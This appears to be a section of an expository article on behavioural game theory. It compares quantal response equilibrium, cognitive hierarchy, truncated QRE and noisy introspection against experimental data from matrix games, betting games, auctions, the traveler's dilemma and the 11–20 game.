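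Cognitive hierarchy wins clearly in a version of matching pennies:

| | L | R | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 50, 10 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
| **D** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |
| **D** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |

This is the example game with every payoff multiplied by ten and then increased by ten, and with D and R each listed twice. Rogers and colleagues call the duplicates clones. They included them because a logit player is more likely to choose an action when it is listed twice, while a player who always gives the exact best response has no reason to choose it more often.

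Row players chose U 78 percent of the time, and Column players chose L 71 percent of the time. Against Rows who choose U that often, L earns Column 12.2 on average and R earns 17.8, so most Columns picked the worse action. A logit player with correct beliefs would choose L at most a third of the time, whatever their precision, because each copy of R is at least as attractive. QRE and HQRE therefore can't produce the observed choices, and their best fits predict that Columns choose L 33 percent of the time.

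A Column player who thinks Row picks one of the three rows at random expects D two thirds of the time, and so expects a higher payoff from L (16.7) than from R (13.3). Cognitive hierarchy includes many such Column players, and it predicts L half the time and U 73 percent of the time. It scores 58 in this game, against 72 for QRE. The best fit of TQRE has no noise at any level above 0, which makes it the same as cognitive hierarchy.

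Among the 17 games, this is probably the clearest case of people failing to anticipate that opponents will follow their own payoffs, but it isn't conclusive. When Row chooses U, picking L costs Column 10 cents and gives Row 40 cents more, and some people may have been glad to make that trade. L is also the only column without a duplicate, which might have drawn attention to it.

### A bet that nobody should accept

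The same students also played 25 rounds of a betting game, which produced 1,850 choices. In each round, one of four equally likely states is true. If both players bet, they receive the payoffs below.

| State | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either player declines, they play a different game worth 36 on average. Rogers and colleagues used this game instead of a fixed payment so that people who enjoy gambling would have no special reason to bet. Player 1 learns only which pair the state is in, A and B or C and D. Player 2 learns the state exactly if it is A or D, and otherwise learns only that it is B or C.

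Player 2 should obviously decline in state A. Player 1 should then decline when told "A or B", because the bet pays Player 1 well only in A, where Player 2 won't accept it. That removes Player 2's chance of winning in B, so Player 2 should decline when told "B or C". Player 1 then can't win in C and should decline when told "C or D". If both players reason this way and trust each other to do so, they never both bet.

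Player 2 made the easy decisions well, betting 5.5 percent of the time in state A and 96.7 percent in state D. Earlier experiments with very low stakes had found error rates of around 20 percent in both states. But when the state was B or C, Player 2 bet about 45 percent of the time. Betting lost money on average in every situation except D, and people bet less often where the average loss was larger.

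TQRE again fits best, with the lowest score, 1024. QRE and HQRE both score 1052, because the best-fitting HQRE gives everyone the same precision, and cognitive hierarchy scores 1074. QRE can account for the frequent bets on "B or C" only with a low λ, which also makes Player 2 err too often in the easy cases. QRE predicts betting 13 percent of the time in A and 79 percent in D, while TQRE predicts 5 and 95 percent. Players in TQRE can be precise and still bet on "B or C", because they overestimate how often Player 1 accepts bad bets.

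Betting remained common and declined slowly over the 25 rounds. Allowing the average number of reasoning steps to grow during the session improved the fit of the cognitive hierarchy model by only about twelve points. Repetition can in principle substitute for knowing others' precision, but 25 rounds were not enough in this game.

### Differences between people

In the 17 matrix games, letting precision vary between players barely improved the fit when players were assumed to have correct beliefs. HQRE did not fit significantly better than QRE in any single game, and over all games it gained nine points out of 1,192. But Rogers and colleagues fitted these models to group totals, which can hide large differences between players, as they did in the earlier HQRE example.

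An auction experiment with several choices per person gave a different result. In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) had 46 Caltech students bid in pairs for an object. Each bidder privately saw a signal, a number from 0 to 10, and the object was worth the larger of the two signals. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, people bid their own signal. The students bid once for each possible signal, without feedback. When their signal was below 5, their median bid stayed between about 3 and 5, well above most of these signals. With higher signals, they bid only slightly more than the signal.

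Underestimating others' precision can explain this pattern. If the other person bids at random, their bid contains no information about their signal, so the best bid is the object's average value given one's own signal, which is 5 for a signal of 0, 6.36 for a signal of 5 and 10 for a signal of 10. Correct beliefs with noisy choices can also explain it. Overbidding against someone who bids their signal never loses money, because the winner never pays more than the object is worth, so noisy players will overbid often.

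With one λ for everyone and correct beliefs, the score is 1448. Giving each person their own λ lowers it to 1318. Replacing correct beliefs with level-k beliefs while keeping a single λ gives 1346, and making both changes gives 1281, the best fit. Camerer and colleagues found the same order among the models with individual precisions when they reanalysed data from 108 people in an earlier experiment. People's precision seems to differ, and allowing for mistaken beliefs improves the fit even when the model accounts for those differences.

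The mistake could also be about something other than precision. In a rival model, bidders know how often others make each bid but overlook that low bids tend to come from people with low signals. This model scores 1290, and its fit was not significantly different from that of the level-k version in a statistical test. For 31 of the 46 students, no model was significantly better than the others. Camerer and colleagues didn't estimate attributed precision separately.

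They also had the students bid against a computer that repeated each student's own earlier bids, which the student could see. Nobody had to guess how careful this opponent was, yet median bids barely changed. The researchers who first ran the experiment took a similar result as evidence that wrong beliefs about others did not cause the overbidding. Camerer and colleagues reply that this argument assumes exact best responses. A student who had bid close to their signals loses nothing by bidding higher against their own earlier bids, and an imprecise bidder reacts weakly to any change of opponent. Models with noise therefore predict little change, whether or not the students' beliefs were wrong.

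### How low is attributed precision?

Estimating attributed precision directly can give an extreme answer. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*, combined 3,600 choices, 400 from each of nine experiments, including the one by Rogers and colleagues. They fitted the quantal level-k model, in which level-2 players may be wrong about the precision of level-1 players. They used a Bayesian method, which calculates how probable each combination of parameter values is, given the data, and so shows how firmly the data determine each value.

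With payoffs in cents, level-1 players had a median precision (λ) of 3.1. Level-2 players attributed to them a precision between 0.023 and 0.034, about a hundred times lower. When one of two actions is better by one cent, a player with λ = 3.1 picks it 96 percent of the time, and a player with λ = 0.03 picks it 51 percent of the time.

Wright and Leyton-Brown thought this might reflect the difficulty of two-step reasoning, but they also suspected a problem with the model. The level-2 players, supposedly more sophisticated, had a λ of only 0.18, which made them 17 times less precise than the level-1 players. A low attributed precision in this model can also reflect a belief that some opponents choose at random.

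They tested this suspicion by comparing many variants of the model on data held back from the fitting. The table shows the variants in which all levels share one true λ. An entry of 28, for example, means that the model makes the held-back data 10^28 times as likely as random choice does.

| Opponents that players imagine | Highest level | Attributed precision estimated freely | Attributed precision set to the true value |
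|---|---|---|---|
| Next level down only | 2 | 28.64 | 26.18 |
| All lower levels | 2 | 27.90 | 27.44 |
| Next level down only | 3 | 30.35 | 27.27 |
| All lower levels | 3 | 30.29 | 29.47 |

Making the attributed precision a free parameter improves the prediction by a factor of several hundred or more when players imagine only the next level down, but by a factor of only about three to seven when they imagine all lower levels. A very low attributed precision therefore seems to help mostly because it stands in for the belief that some opponents choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the model in the bottom right of the table, which has four parameters, compared with eight for the slightly better version beside it. In the recommended model, λ is around 0.20 for everyone above level 0.

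Their result eliminates the hundredfold gap but not underestimation. Players in the recommended model know the λ that other strategic players use, but they still believe that nobody else reasons as far as they do, so they expect a larger share of random opponents than they face. Whether this counts as underestimating precision depends on whether random players are treated as having the lowest precision, as in TQRE, or as a separate type.

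### Ninety thousand choices

A far larger experiment also supports a separate attributed precision. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people online. A computer program generated 2,416 games with two actions per player, so the researchers did not pick them to favour any theory. Each person played 20 of these games, with a new partner each time and no feedback.

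Completeness measures how well a model predicts choices, on a scale where random choice scores 0 percent and a neural network trained to predict choices directly from the payoff tables scores 100 percent. QRE with an allowance for risk aversion reaches 78 percent when players believe that others are as precise as they are. Estimating the precision players attribute to others separately from their own raises this to 86 percent. The gain is almost the same when players reason two steps (from 79 to 86 percent) or three (from 79 to 86.5 percent).

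One-step players, who assume that the opponent chooses at random, reach 82 percent. Assuming that people ignore their opponents' incentives altogether is therefore more accurate than assuming that they think others are as precise as themselves. Since 86 percent is higher still, people most likely consider those incentives but give them too little weight.

Zhu and colleagues don't state how much people underestimate each other, but their supplementary regressions allow a rough estimate. In the two-step model with precision varying from game to game, the averages are about 9.3 for a player's own precision and 1.1 for the precision a player attributes to others. This ratio of more than eight to one is open to the same doubt as Wright and Leyton-Brown's hundredfold gap, because none of the models compared lets a player expect a mixture of random and more thoughtful opponents. The fits also describe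 an average participant, since Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games, not between people.

Those differences were large. When a neural network set players' own precision for each game, the completeness of the two-step model rose from 86 to 94 percent. It rose to 96 percent when the network also set the precision players attributed to others. People were less precise, for example, in games with more variable payoffs and in games that take more steps of reasoning to solve. Such differences may be why Rogers and colleagues needed such different values of λ in different games.

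A player who understood this would expect opponents to make more mistakes in harder games. Features of the games, such as the spread of payoffs and the number of steps needed, explained 33 percent of the variation in players' own precision but only 2 percent of the variation in attributed precision. People may have a fairly fixed idea of how careless others are and not adjust it to the difficulty of the game. Alternatively, the estimates of attributed precision for single games may be too rough to show a pattern, because attributed precision affects choices only indirectly, through what a player expects the other to do.

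## What if reasoning gets noisier with each further step?

In subjective QRE, Row may be wrong about Column's precision but still works out the consequences of that belief without error. In noisy introspection (Goeree and Holt, 2004), the reasoning itself contains errors. Row's choice is a noisy response to a conjecture about what Column will do. That conjecture is a noisier response to a second conjecture, about what Column expects Row to do, and so on. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, compare this to a chess player who finds it harder to picture the board with each further move ahead.

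### The chain of conjectures

Papers on noisy introspection replace λ with the noise parameter μ = 1/λ, so μ = 0 gives an exact best response, and a very large μ gives a coin flip. Let φ_μ stand for the rule that takes a belief about the other player and returns the logit choice probabilities. The model's prediction is

φ_μ0(φ_μ1(φ_μ2( … φ_μn(starting belief) … )))

as the number of steps n grows without limit. The calculation starts with the innermost bracket and works outwards. The noise in the player's own choice is μ0, the noise in the conjecture about the other player is μ1, and so on. Goeree and Holt require that μ0 ≤ μ1 ≤ μ2 and so on, and that the noise eventually grows without limit.

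Infinitely many noise parameters can't be estimated from data, so noise is usually assumed to grow by a constant factor t at each step, which gives μ1 = μ0 × t, μ2 = μ0 × t², and so on. Two numbers, μ0 and t, then determine every noise parameter.

The next table shows the example game with μ0 = 1 and t = 2. The first row gives the players' actual choices, and each row below goes one step deeper into their reasoning.

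| μ | Row's reasoning | Column's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row chooses U: 0.800 | Column chooses L: 0.413 |
| 2 | Row expects L: 0.477 | Column expects U: 0.676 |
| 4 | Row thinks Column expects U: 0.592 | Column thinks Row expects L: 0.494 |
| 8 | one step deeper, L: 0.499 | one step deeper, U: 0.547 |
| 16 | U: 0.523 | L: 0.500 |
| 32 | L: 0.500 | U: 0.512 |

The deepest conjectures give the two actions nearly equal probability. Reading up Row's side of the table, we see that Row thinks Column expects U to be played 59 percent of the time. Given that expectation, L is worth 0.18 less to Column than R, and with μ = 2 this difference lowers the probability of L only to 0.477. U is then worth 1.38 more to Row than D, so Row chooses U 80 percent of the time.

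Row chooses U more often than in the QRE with the same noise (80 percent of the time instead of 72), because Row expects Column to avoid L less strongly. Both players also misjudge each other. Row expects Column to choose L 48 percent of the time, but Column chooses it 41 percent of the time. Column expects Row to choose U 68 percent of the time, but Row chooses it 80 percent of the time. Goeree and Holt call such gaps surprises and think they are likely when people play a game only once.

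The factor t determines how far the prediction moves away from QRE:

| t (with μ0 = 1) | Row chooses U | Column chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (QRE) | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 1.5 | 0.776 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.413 |
| 4.1 | 0.816 | 0.455 |
| no limit | 0.818 | 0.500 |

In the last line, each player responds to a coin flip and thinks no further.

### Why the starting belief washes out

The chain has to begin with some belief, and the model would be of little use if the prediction depended on which one. Suppose Row's chain has only the first four steps, with noise of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Row then chooses U with probability 0.798 if the starting belief is that Row will certainly choose D, and with probability 0.802 if it is that Row will certainly choose U.

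The starting belief loses its influence because a noisy response reacts weakly to a change in belief. In the example game, a change in Row's belief about L changes Row's probability of U by at most 1.25/μ times as much. For Column, the limit is 0.5/μ. Multiplying these limits along the chain gives the largest effect the starting belief can have. For the four steps above, the product is 0.006, and two further steps reduce it to less than 0.00001.

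The steps near the top can magnify differences if their noise is low. But noise grows without limit further down, so only finitely many steps can do this, and the product always goes to zero. Adding steps at the bottom therefore changes the prediction less and less, and it settles on the same value from any starting belief. Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, add that the limit still exists when each person has their own noise parameters.

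This also explains why the loop in the first section settled at λ = 1 but not at λ = 2. With constant noise, two steps together multiply a difference by at most 0.625/μ². This bound is 0.625 when μ = 1, so differences must shrink, but it is 2.5 when μ = 0.5, so they may not shrink. If the noise starts at μ0 = 0.5 and doubles at each step, noisy introspection still gives a definite prediction of 0.894 for U and 0.232 for L.

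Noisy introspection gives a single prediction even when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. At λ = 4, this game has three logit QRE in which both players behave alike. They choose A almost always in the first, 24 percent of the time in the second, and 2 percent of the time in the third. A researcher who uses QRE needs a further rule to pick one. Noisy introspection with μ0 = 0.25 and t = 2 predicts that each player chooses A 99.9 percent of the time.

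A unique prediction can still be a bad one. The chain effectively starts from a coin flip, so the model favours whichever choice does better against a player who chooses at random. If these two players came from a place where everyone chooses B, the model would still predict A, because conventions don't appear in the payoff table. And if A and B had the same payoffs, it would predict that each player chooses A half the time, however precise the players were.

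### Other models as special cases

If the noise stays at μ in every step and the chain of reasoning converges, the result is a QRE, because another step leaves the probabilities unchanged. Constant noise violates the requirement that noise grow without limit, so QRE is a boundary case of the model, and neither convergence nor uniqueness is guaranteed.

Setting the noise to zero for the first k steps and to infinity after that produces level-k players. With k = 3, Row chooses D, as the level-3 Row did in the first section. The match is exact only if level-0 players choose at random, which some versions of level-k don't assume. Goeree and colleagues let people differ in how far they reason by using a related set of chains, in which noise is constant for a fixed number of steps and then infinite.

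Quantal level-k can also be described as a chain of noise levels. Its level-2 players choose with noise μ0, attribute noise μ1 to level-1 players and think no further, so the next noise level is infinite. But noisy introspection requires μ1 to be at least as large as μ0, so players can't think that others are more precise than they are. When all players share one chain, as in Goeree and Holt's applications, they never overestimate each other's precision. Truncated QRE has the same limitation for a different reason.

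Without a rule for how noise grows, the model rules out fairly little, since it can mimic QRE, level-k and much in between. Assuming that noise grows by a constant factor t at each step narrows its predictions, but Goeree and Holt chose that form for simplicity. Reasoning can get harder with each step without getting harder by the same factor each time.

Goeree and Holt contrast their model with rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced separately in 1984. A rationalizable player chooses a best response to some belief about the other player, where the other also chooses a best response to some belief, and so on without end. The theory removes every action that is never a best response, then repeats this with the remaining actions until there are none left to remove. In the example game, it removes nothing. U is a best response if Row expects enough L, D is a best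 response otherwise, and each of Column's actions is also a best response to some belief. Rationalizability therefore permits any behaviour in this game. Replacing the best responses with logit responses that get noisier with each further step leaves only one pair of choice probabilities, which Goeree and colleagues call the noisy rationalizable strategy.

### The traveler's dilemma

Rationalizability can also predict too much. In the traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu devised in 1994, an airline has lost identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim a value. In Goeree and Holt's version, claims are whole numbers of cents from 180 to 300. Both travellers receive the lower of the two claims. Whoever made the lower claim also receives a bonus R, which the other traveller pays as a penalty.

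If the other player claims 250, a claim of 249 pays 249 + R, while a claim of 250 pays 250. Undercutting by one cent therefore always pays more than matching when R is above 1, and a claim of 300 is never a best response. Once both players rule out 300, 299 is never a best response either, and the same reasoning rules out every claim above 180. So 180 is the only rationalizable claim and the only Nash equilibrium, whether R is 5 or 180.

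Fifty students played the game once with each bonus, playing other games in between. When R was 180, close to 80 percent of them made the Nash claim, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, roughly the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average claim was 280.

Noisy introspection accounts for this difference because the chain of reasoning starts from spread-out beliefs. With R = 5, the best claim against someone equally likely to make any claim is 290 or 291, and claiming 300 instead costs only 0.4 cents on average. With R = 180, the best claim against the same opponent is 180, and every additional cent claimed costs between 2 and 3 cents on average. When R is small, further steps of reasoning do little to lower claims. Each exact step takes off one cent, so a player who starts at 290 needs 110 more steps to reach 180, and growing noise makes further steps ineffective long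 before that.

The experiment provides strong evidence against Nash equilibrium and rationalizability, but little evidence about the later steps of noisy introspection. As Goeree and Holt acknowledge, the claims of a player who treats all of the other player's claims as equally likely, responds to that belief, and reasons no further already roughly match the data under both bonuses. Caution doesn't explain the difference between the bonuses well, since the safest claim is 180 under both. Some students may have hoped to cooperate when R was 5, because two claims of 300 give the largest total payment and a student loses little if the other person undercuts.

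QRE can also produce the effect. In an earlier experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, which Goeree and Holt summarise, people played the game repeatedly with changing partners and made claims from 80 to 200. In the last three periods, the average claim was 195 with a bonus of 5, 119 with a bonus of 20 and 81 with a bonus of 80. By then players had had time to learn what others do, and logit equilibrium came close to the distribution of their claims.

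### A game that needs a second step

Goeree and Holt find better evidence for deeper reasoning in two matching pennies games from the same study. The first is the example game with the prize raised from 4 to 7, each unit worth 40 cents, and 40 cents added to every payoff, so Row gets 320 cents in the cell with the big prize. In the second game, Row gets only 44 cents in that cell, so D is usually the more attractive action. Column's payoffs are the same in both games, and Column is indifferent if she expects Row to choose either action with equal probability.

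Even so, 84 percent of Column players chose R in the first game and 80 percent chose L in the second. Most of them evidently anticipated that Row would choose the action with the largest possible payoff. Most Column players in Rogers and colleagues' version with duplicated actions did not anticipate Row's choice, so people don't take this second step in every game.

Each of these percentages comes from only 25 people, but the data are enough to try the model on. The table compares the observed choices with predictions from two pairs of parameter values, chosen to suit the first and second games respectively. μ0 is in cents.

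| | U, prize 320 | L, prize 320 | U, prize 44 | L, prize 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 96% | 16% | 8% | 80% |
| μ0 = 20, t = 2 | 97% | 15% | 30% | 61% |
| μ0 = 7, t = 4.1 | 100% | 0.4% | 8% | 85% |

With the right parameters, noisy introspection comes close to the observed choices in either game. Its second parameter gives it an advantage over QRE, which, if both players have the same λ, never puts U above 85 percent in the first game or below 34 percent in the second, whatever the value of λ. But neither pair of values works well in both games. The pair that fits the first game gets the direction of the effect right in the second but understates its size. The pair that fits the second game predicts that almost nobody will choose L in the first, where four of the 25 Column players did.

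Goeree and Holt suggest that the best-fitting noise will differ between games of very different complexity, and that the estimates could then be used to measure how complex a game is. That may be useful for describing games people have already played, but a researcher predicting behaviour in a new game needs to know the noise in advance. These two games are also about equally complex.

### Thirty-seven games and ten data sets

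Goeree and Holt use one pair of values for games of similar complexity. They fitted the model to data from 37 simple matrix games, each played once, and estimated t at 4.1. Precision therefore falls to about a quarter at each step. A player with λ = 1 predicts the other player as if λ were 0.24, and predicts the other's prediction as if λ were 0.06. They note that this is roughly in line with estimates by Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker from experiments in which people choose one after another and can learn from earlier choices.

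A factor of four also falls between the previous section's rough estimates of three from Rogers and colleagues' data and more than eight from Zhu and colleagues' data. It is open to the same doubt as those estimates, because a high t could instead reflect a belief that many opponents choose at random.

At the estimate t = 4.1, thinking about what others think you think has almost no influence on behaviour. In the example game, the model predicts that Row chooses U with probability 0.816, compared with 0.818 if Row treated Column's choice as a coin flip and reasoned no further. A second step noticeably changes only Column's choice probability, which is 0.455 instead of 0.5. A model that cut the endless chain of reasoning after two steps would predict nearly the same choices.

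Adding a parameter to a model usually improves its fit to the data used to estimate it, so a fairer test uses games left out of the fitting. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* compares noisy introspection with four other models in this way, using 13,863 choices in 142 games from ten earlier studies. Noisy introspection and QRE tended to do well on the same data sets. On all but two, they either both did better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy or both did worse. On those two, noisy introspection did better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy, while QRE did worse.

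On the pooled data, level-k and cognitive hierarchy predicted better than both QRE and noisy introspection, and quantal level-k predicted best. One likely reason is that the version of noisy introspection tested gives all players the same μ0 and t, so their reasoning is equally prone to error. Quantal level-k instead includes a mixture of players who choose at random, think one step ahead or think two steps ahead.

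A model that fails to predict combined choices can also still describe many individuals. *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players* (Wolff, 2023) reports on simple games in which players do better by not matching each other. None of the popular behavioural models, including noisy introspection, predicted the most common pattern in the combined choices. Noisy introspection still accounted for about half of the individual observations, and Wolff attributes the mismatch to a kind of behaviour existing models leave out.

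## Do players expect noise, and what must still be common knowledge?

Noisy introspection drops QRE's requirement that players are right about each other's errors. Yet Goeree and colleagues, in their study of the 11–20 game, attribute "common knowledge of noise" to both models. They mean that players make errors, expect others to make errors and choose accordingly. The phrase doesn't imply that anyone knows how large the errors are.

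In the previous section's example with t = 2, Row expected Column to make errors but overestimated them. In a QRE, Row would have estimated them correctly. A level-2 player in the level-k model expects no errors, because they think the other player gives an exact best response. Researchers who fit level-k to data usually add noise to the players' choices, but the players don't expect it.

### Why 19 is attractive

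Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the 11–20 game in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also receives a bonus of 20. If a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. In their experiment, 6 percent of people asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17.

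These choices fit both level-k and QRE. Given these frequencies, asking for 17 earned 23 on average, and asking for 18 or 19 earned slightly more than 20. A noisy player who predicted the frequencies correctly would therefore choose these amounts often.

To separate the models, Goeree and colleagues put the ten amounts in a row of boxes and gave the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the other's. They used three orders:

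| Order | Boxes from left to right |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 |
| Moderate | 14, 13, 12, 11, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 20 |
| Extreme | 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20 |

If a level-0 player takes 20, level-k predicts that a level-1 player takes the box next to it, a level-2 player the one after that, and so on, whatever order the amounts are in. In the extreme order, a level-1 player would ask for 11, and only a level-9 player would ask for 19.

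People asked for high amounts whatever the order of the boxes, and a substantial share of them chose 19 in the extreme order. Choosing 19 gives up only 1 compared with a certain 20, so it earns more on average than 20 if the other player picks the box to its right more than 5 percent of the time. Choosing 11 gives up 9, so in the extreme order it earns more than 20 on average only if the other player picks 20 more than 45 percent of the time. People picked 20 in 27 percent of their choices there, so 11 earned about 16.4 on average. Choosing 11 therefore makes sense for a player who is certain that the other will take 20, but not for one who expects varied choices.

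But choosing 19 doesn't require an accurate idea of how noisy others are. Against a player who picks boxes at random, 19 earns 21 on average in every order, more than any other box. So in a level-k model where level 0 chooses at random, level-1 players also choose 19 in the extreme order. Level-2 players expect 19, find no box to its left and take 20. This version goes wrong at level 3, where players expect 20 and take 11.

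### Fitting one game and predicting five

The participants were 144 students in Zurich. Half played the three orders above, and the other half played the same orders with amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. Each student played each game three times under slightly different payment rules, without feedback. Before the third time, they guessed how many of the other 23 people in their session would choose each box, and earned more for better guesses.

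The version of noisy introspection used here has levels, like level-k. Level 0 chooses at random, and each higher level gives a logit response to the choices of the level below. All levels above 0 have the same noise parameter μ, and their shares follow a Poisson distribution. A level-2 player therefore knows exactly how noisy a level-1 player is, but wrongly believes that everyone else is at level 1. Players in this version misjudge how far others reason, whereas in Goeree and Holt's original version they misjudge the size of the noise.

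At the fitted value of μ = 1.86, a level-1 player chooses 19 about 34 percent of the time in every order. A level-2 player in the baseline order chooses 18 about 61 percent of the time, because 18 is to the left of 19. In the extreme order nothing is to the left of 19, and a level-2 player chooses 19 62 percent of the time. This choice is sensible because level-1 players pick 18, the box to the right of 19, about 20 percent of the time. A level-2 player who ignored the noise in level-1 choices would not have this reason to choose 19.

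Goeree and colleagues fitted each model to choices in the baseline 11–20 game, then used it to predict choices in the other five games and beliefs in all six. A model scores 0 percent if it predicts only as well as the assumption that people choose (or expect) every box equally often, and 100 percent if it reproduces the observed frequencies.

| Model | Choices | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy introspection | 81.3% | 63.7% |
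| QRE | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Nash equilibrium with logit errors | 62.7% | 44.3% |
| Level-k with logit errors, level 0 takes 20 | 60.1% | −5.0% |
| Level-k with logit errors, level 0 chooses at random | 48.5% | −0.9% |

The two models in which players expect errors do best on both measures. Versions of Nash and level-k with errors that didn't depend on payoffs predicted choices much less accurately than the versions in the table. Nash's belief score also benefits from an extra parameter fitted to the beliefs themselves.

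The gap between noisy introspection and the best level-k version in predicting choices depends partly on the assumption that each person stays at one level across all the games. When people can be at different levels in different games, noisy introspection scores 82.8 percent and the best level-k version 69.3 percent, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to 14.

Neither noisy introspection nor QRE is clearly better. QRE needs a higher noise parameter of 3.1, which spreads its predictions more evenly over the boxes. Goeree and colleagues point out that this helps its score, because a model that spreads its predictions loses less when it is wrong.

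### Do the stated beliefs show that people expect errors?

Level-k's belief scores are negative because, above the lowest levels, a level-k player is certain which box the other will take. A participant who spreads their guesses over several boxes can't be one of these players, which leaves only the levels with uniform beliefs. The scores are almost exactly what would result if every participant belonged to those levels, with a small penalty because the fitted model assigns only part of the population to them. The belief test is therefore evidence against the assumption of certainty, but not against step-by-step reasoning, which is also part of noisy introspection.

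People were rarely certain. In the 11–20 games, nobody put all 23 people in one box, and 87 percent of the reports spread them over three to seven boxes. In the 1–10 games, 6 percent of the reports put everyone in one box, and 79 percent spread them over three to seven.

Goeree and colleagues take this as evidence of common knowledge of noise, but people could report the same guesses without expecting errors. A participant may think that the other 23 people each respond without error but reason in different ways, and so expect their choices to vary. Players in a cognitive hierarchy hold beliefs of this kind, since they expect a mixture of lower levels. The study left that model out on the grounds that it performs similarly to some of the level-k or Nash models.

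QRE's high score for beliefs also doesn't mean that people held the beliefs QRE requires. The score treats every guess as a draw from the model's predicted distribution, so a model does well if it gets the average guess right. QRE also requires all players in the same position to have the same belief. Goeree and Louis tested this with five variants of matching pennies. Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predict the same choices in all five, but people's choices changed from one variant to another. Their beliefs differed from person to person and didn't match what others did.

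Repeated choices separate the two leading models. In 27 percent of cases, a person chose the same box all three times they played a game, and in 26 percent they chose three different boxes. QRE predicts 6 and 45 percent, because it treats each choice as a fresh draw from the same distribution for everyone. Noisy introspection predicts 17 and 37 percent, which is closer but still significantly different from the data. It comes closer because each person in the model stays at their own level, which makes their repeated choices more alike. This is evidence that people differ, but little evidence about whether their beliefs are correct. Heterogeneous QRE, which also lets people differ but gives them correct beliefs, was not tested.

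### Guesses that are spread out and wrong

In *Heuristic centred-belief players*, Wolff (2025) found similarly spread-out guesses in the games from the end of the previous section, where players do better by not matching each other. In his main game, two people each choose 27, 30 or 33 euros and receive that amount only if the other chooses differently. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players choose these amounts 26, 34 and 40 percent of the time, but the 168 participants chose them 31, 21 and 48 percent of the time. In all 18 versions of the game that Wolff ran, people chose the second-highest prize less often than in the equilibrium.

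After choosing, 58 of the participants estimated how often others chose each amount. They could win 2 euros by getting all three percentages within two percentage points, and only one person did. On average, both those who had chosen 27 and those who had chosen 33 thought that 30 would be the most common choice, but it was the least common.

People still responded fairly sensibly to these mistaken beliefs. Given their own guesses, roughly 60 percent chose the best action, about 30 percent the second best and about 10 percent the worst. A logit response predicts this pattern, in which people choose actions with lower expected payoffs less often. Wolff concludes that QRE fails here because of its assumption about beliefs, not how it turns beliefs into choices.

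He then grouped people by their guesses. The guesses of 31 of the 58 resembled those of a level in noisy introspection, which is why the model is said to account for about half of the individuals. Twenty of these 31 had nearly uniform beliefs, like a level-1 player; eight expected mostly 33, like level 2; and three expected mostly 27 and 33, like level 3. But someone who has not thought about the other player at all might also report nearly uniform beliefs, so only 11 people's guesses suggest any reasoning about what others would do.

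Noisy introspection can explain why few players choose the middle amount, 30. Level-1 players favour 33, and level-2 players avoid 33 by choosing 27. But the model predicts this dip at 30 in only five of the 14 versions where it occurred.

Wolff traces the dip mainly to 13 people, whom he calls heuristic centred-belief players. They expected others to choose 30 about half the time and to split the rest evenly between 27 and 33. Only one of the 13 chose 30. Seven chose 33, the best response to their average belief, and five chose 27, a worse response.

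He found the same pattern in the data of Goeree and colleagues. In the baseline order, 11 of the 72 people had guesses that peaked near the middle of the range, and these people made 58 percent of the requests below 17. Their most common request was 15, which by their own guesses would earn 1.9 less than 17. The pattern didn't appear in the reordered games. In a new experiment, 28 percent of the people with centred guesses in the not-matching game asked for less than 17 in the 11–20 game, compared with just under 10 percent of the others.

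These players expected others' choices to vary a lot, but their guesses don't seem to come from thinking about other people's payoffs or errors. Wolff suggests they may assume that most quantities follow a bell curve, as age or IQ might. If so, a spread-out belief may reflect a habit of guessing rather than a view about how carefully others choose.

### What each model assumes that everyone knows

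Noise makes players need more knowledge of each other. Goeree and Louis illustrate this with a game in which each player has an action that is better whatever the other does:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **D** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

A perfectly precise Row chooses D without knowing anything about Column. A Row with λ = 1 also prefers D, but the advantage of D is 3 if Column chooses L and only 1 if Column chooses R, so Row's belief affects how often Row chooses U by mistake. If both players have λ = 1, Row chooses U 24 percent of the time in the QRE, but only 12 percent if Row expects Column to choose L and R with equal probability. Even a small change in belief changes Row's choice probabilities, whereas the game's Nash equilibrium is the same whatever the players believe.

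The models reduce this burden in different ways. All of them assume that players know the payoff table.

| Model | What everyone knows | What players can be wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | Each player's λ and choice probabilities | Only which action the other happens to take |
| HQRE | The distribution of λ and how each type chooses | The λ of a particular opponent |
| SQRE | How each type chooses | How common each type is |
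| TQRE | How each type chooses and the limit on each type's imagination | The share of types above their own limit |
| Noisy introspection | Nothing about noise | Others' noise, beliefs and choices |

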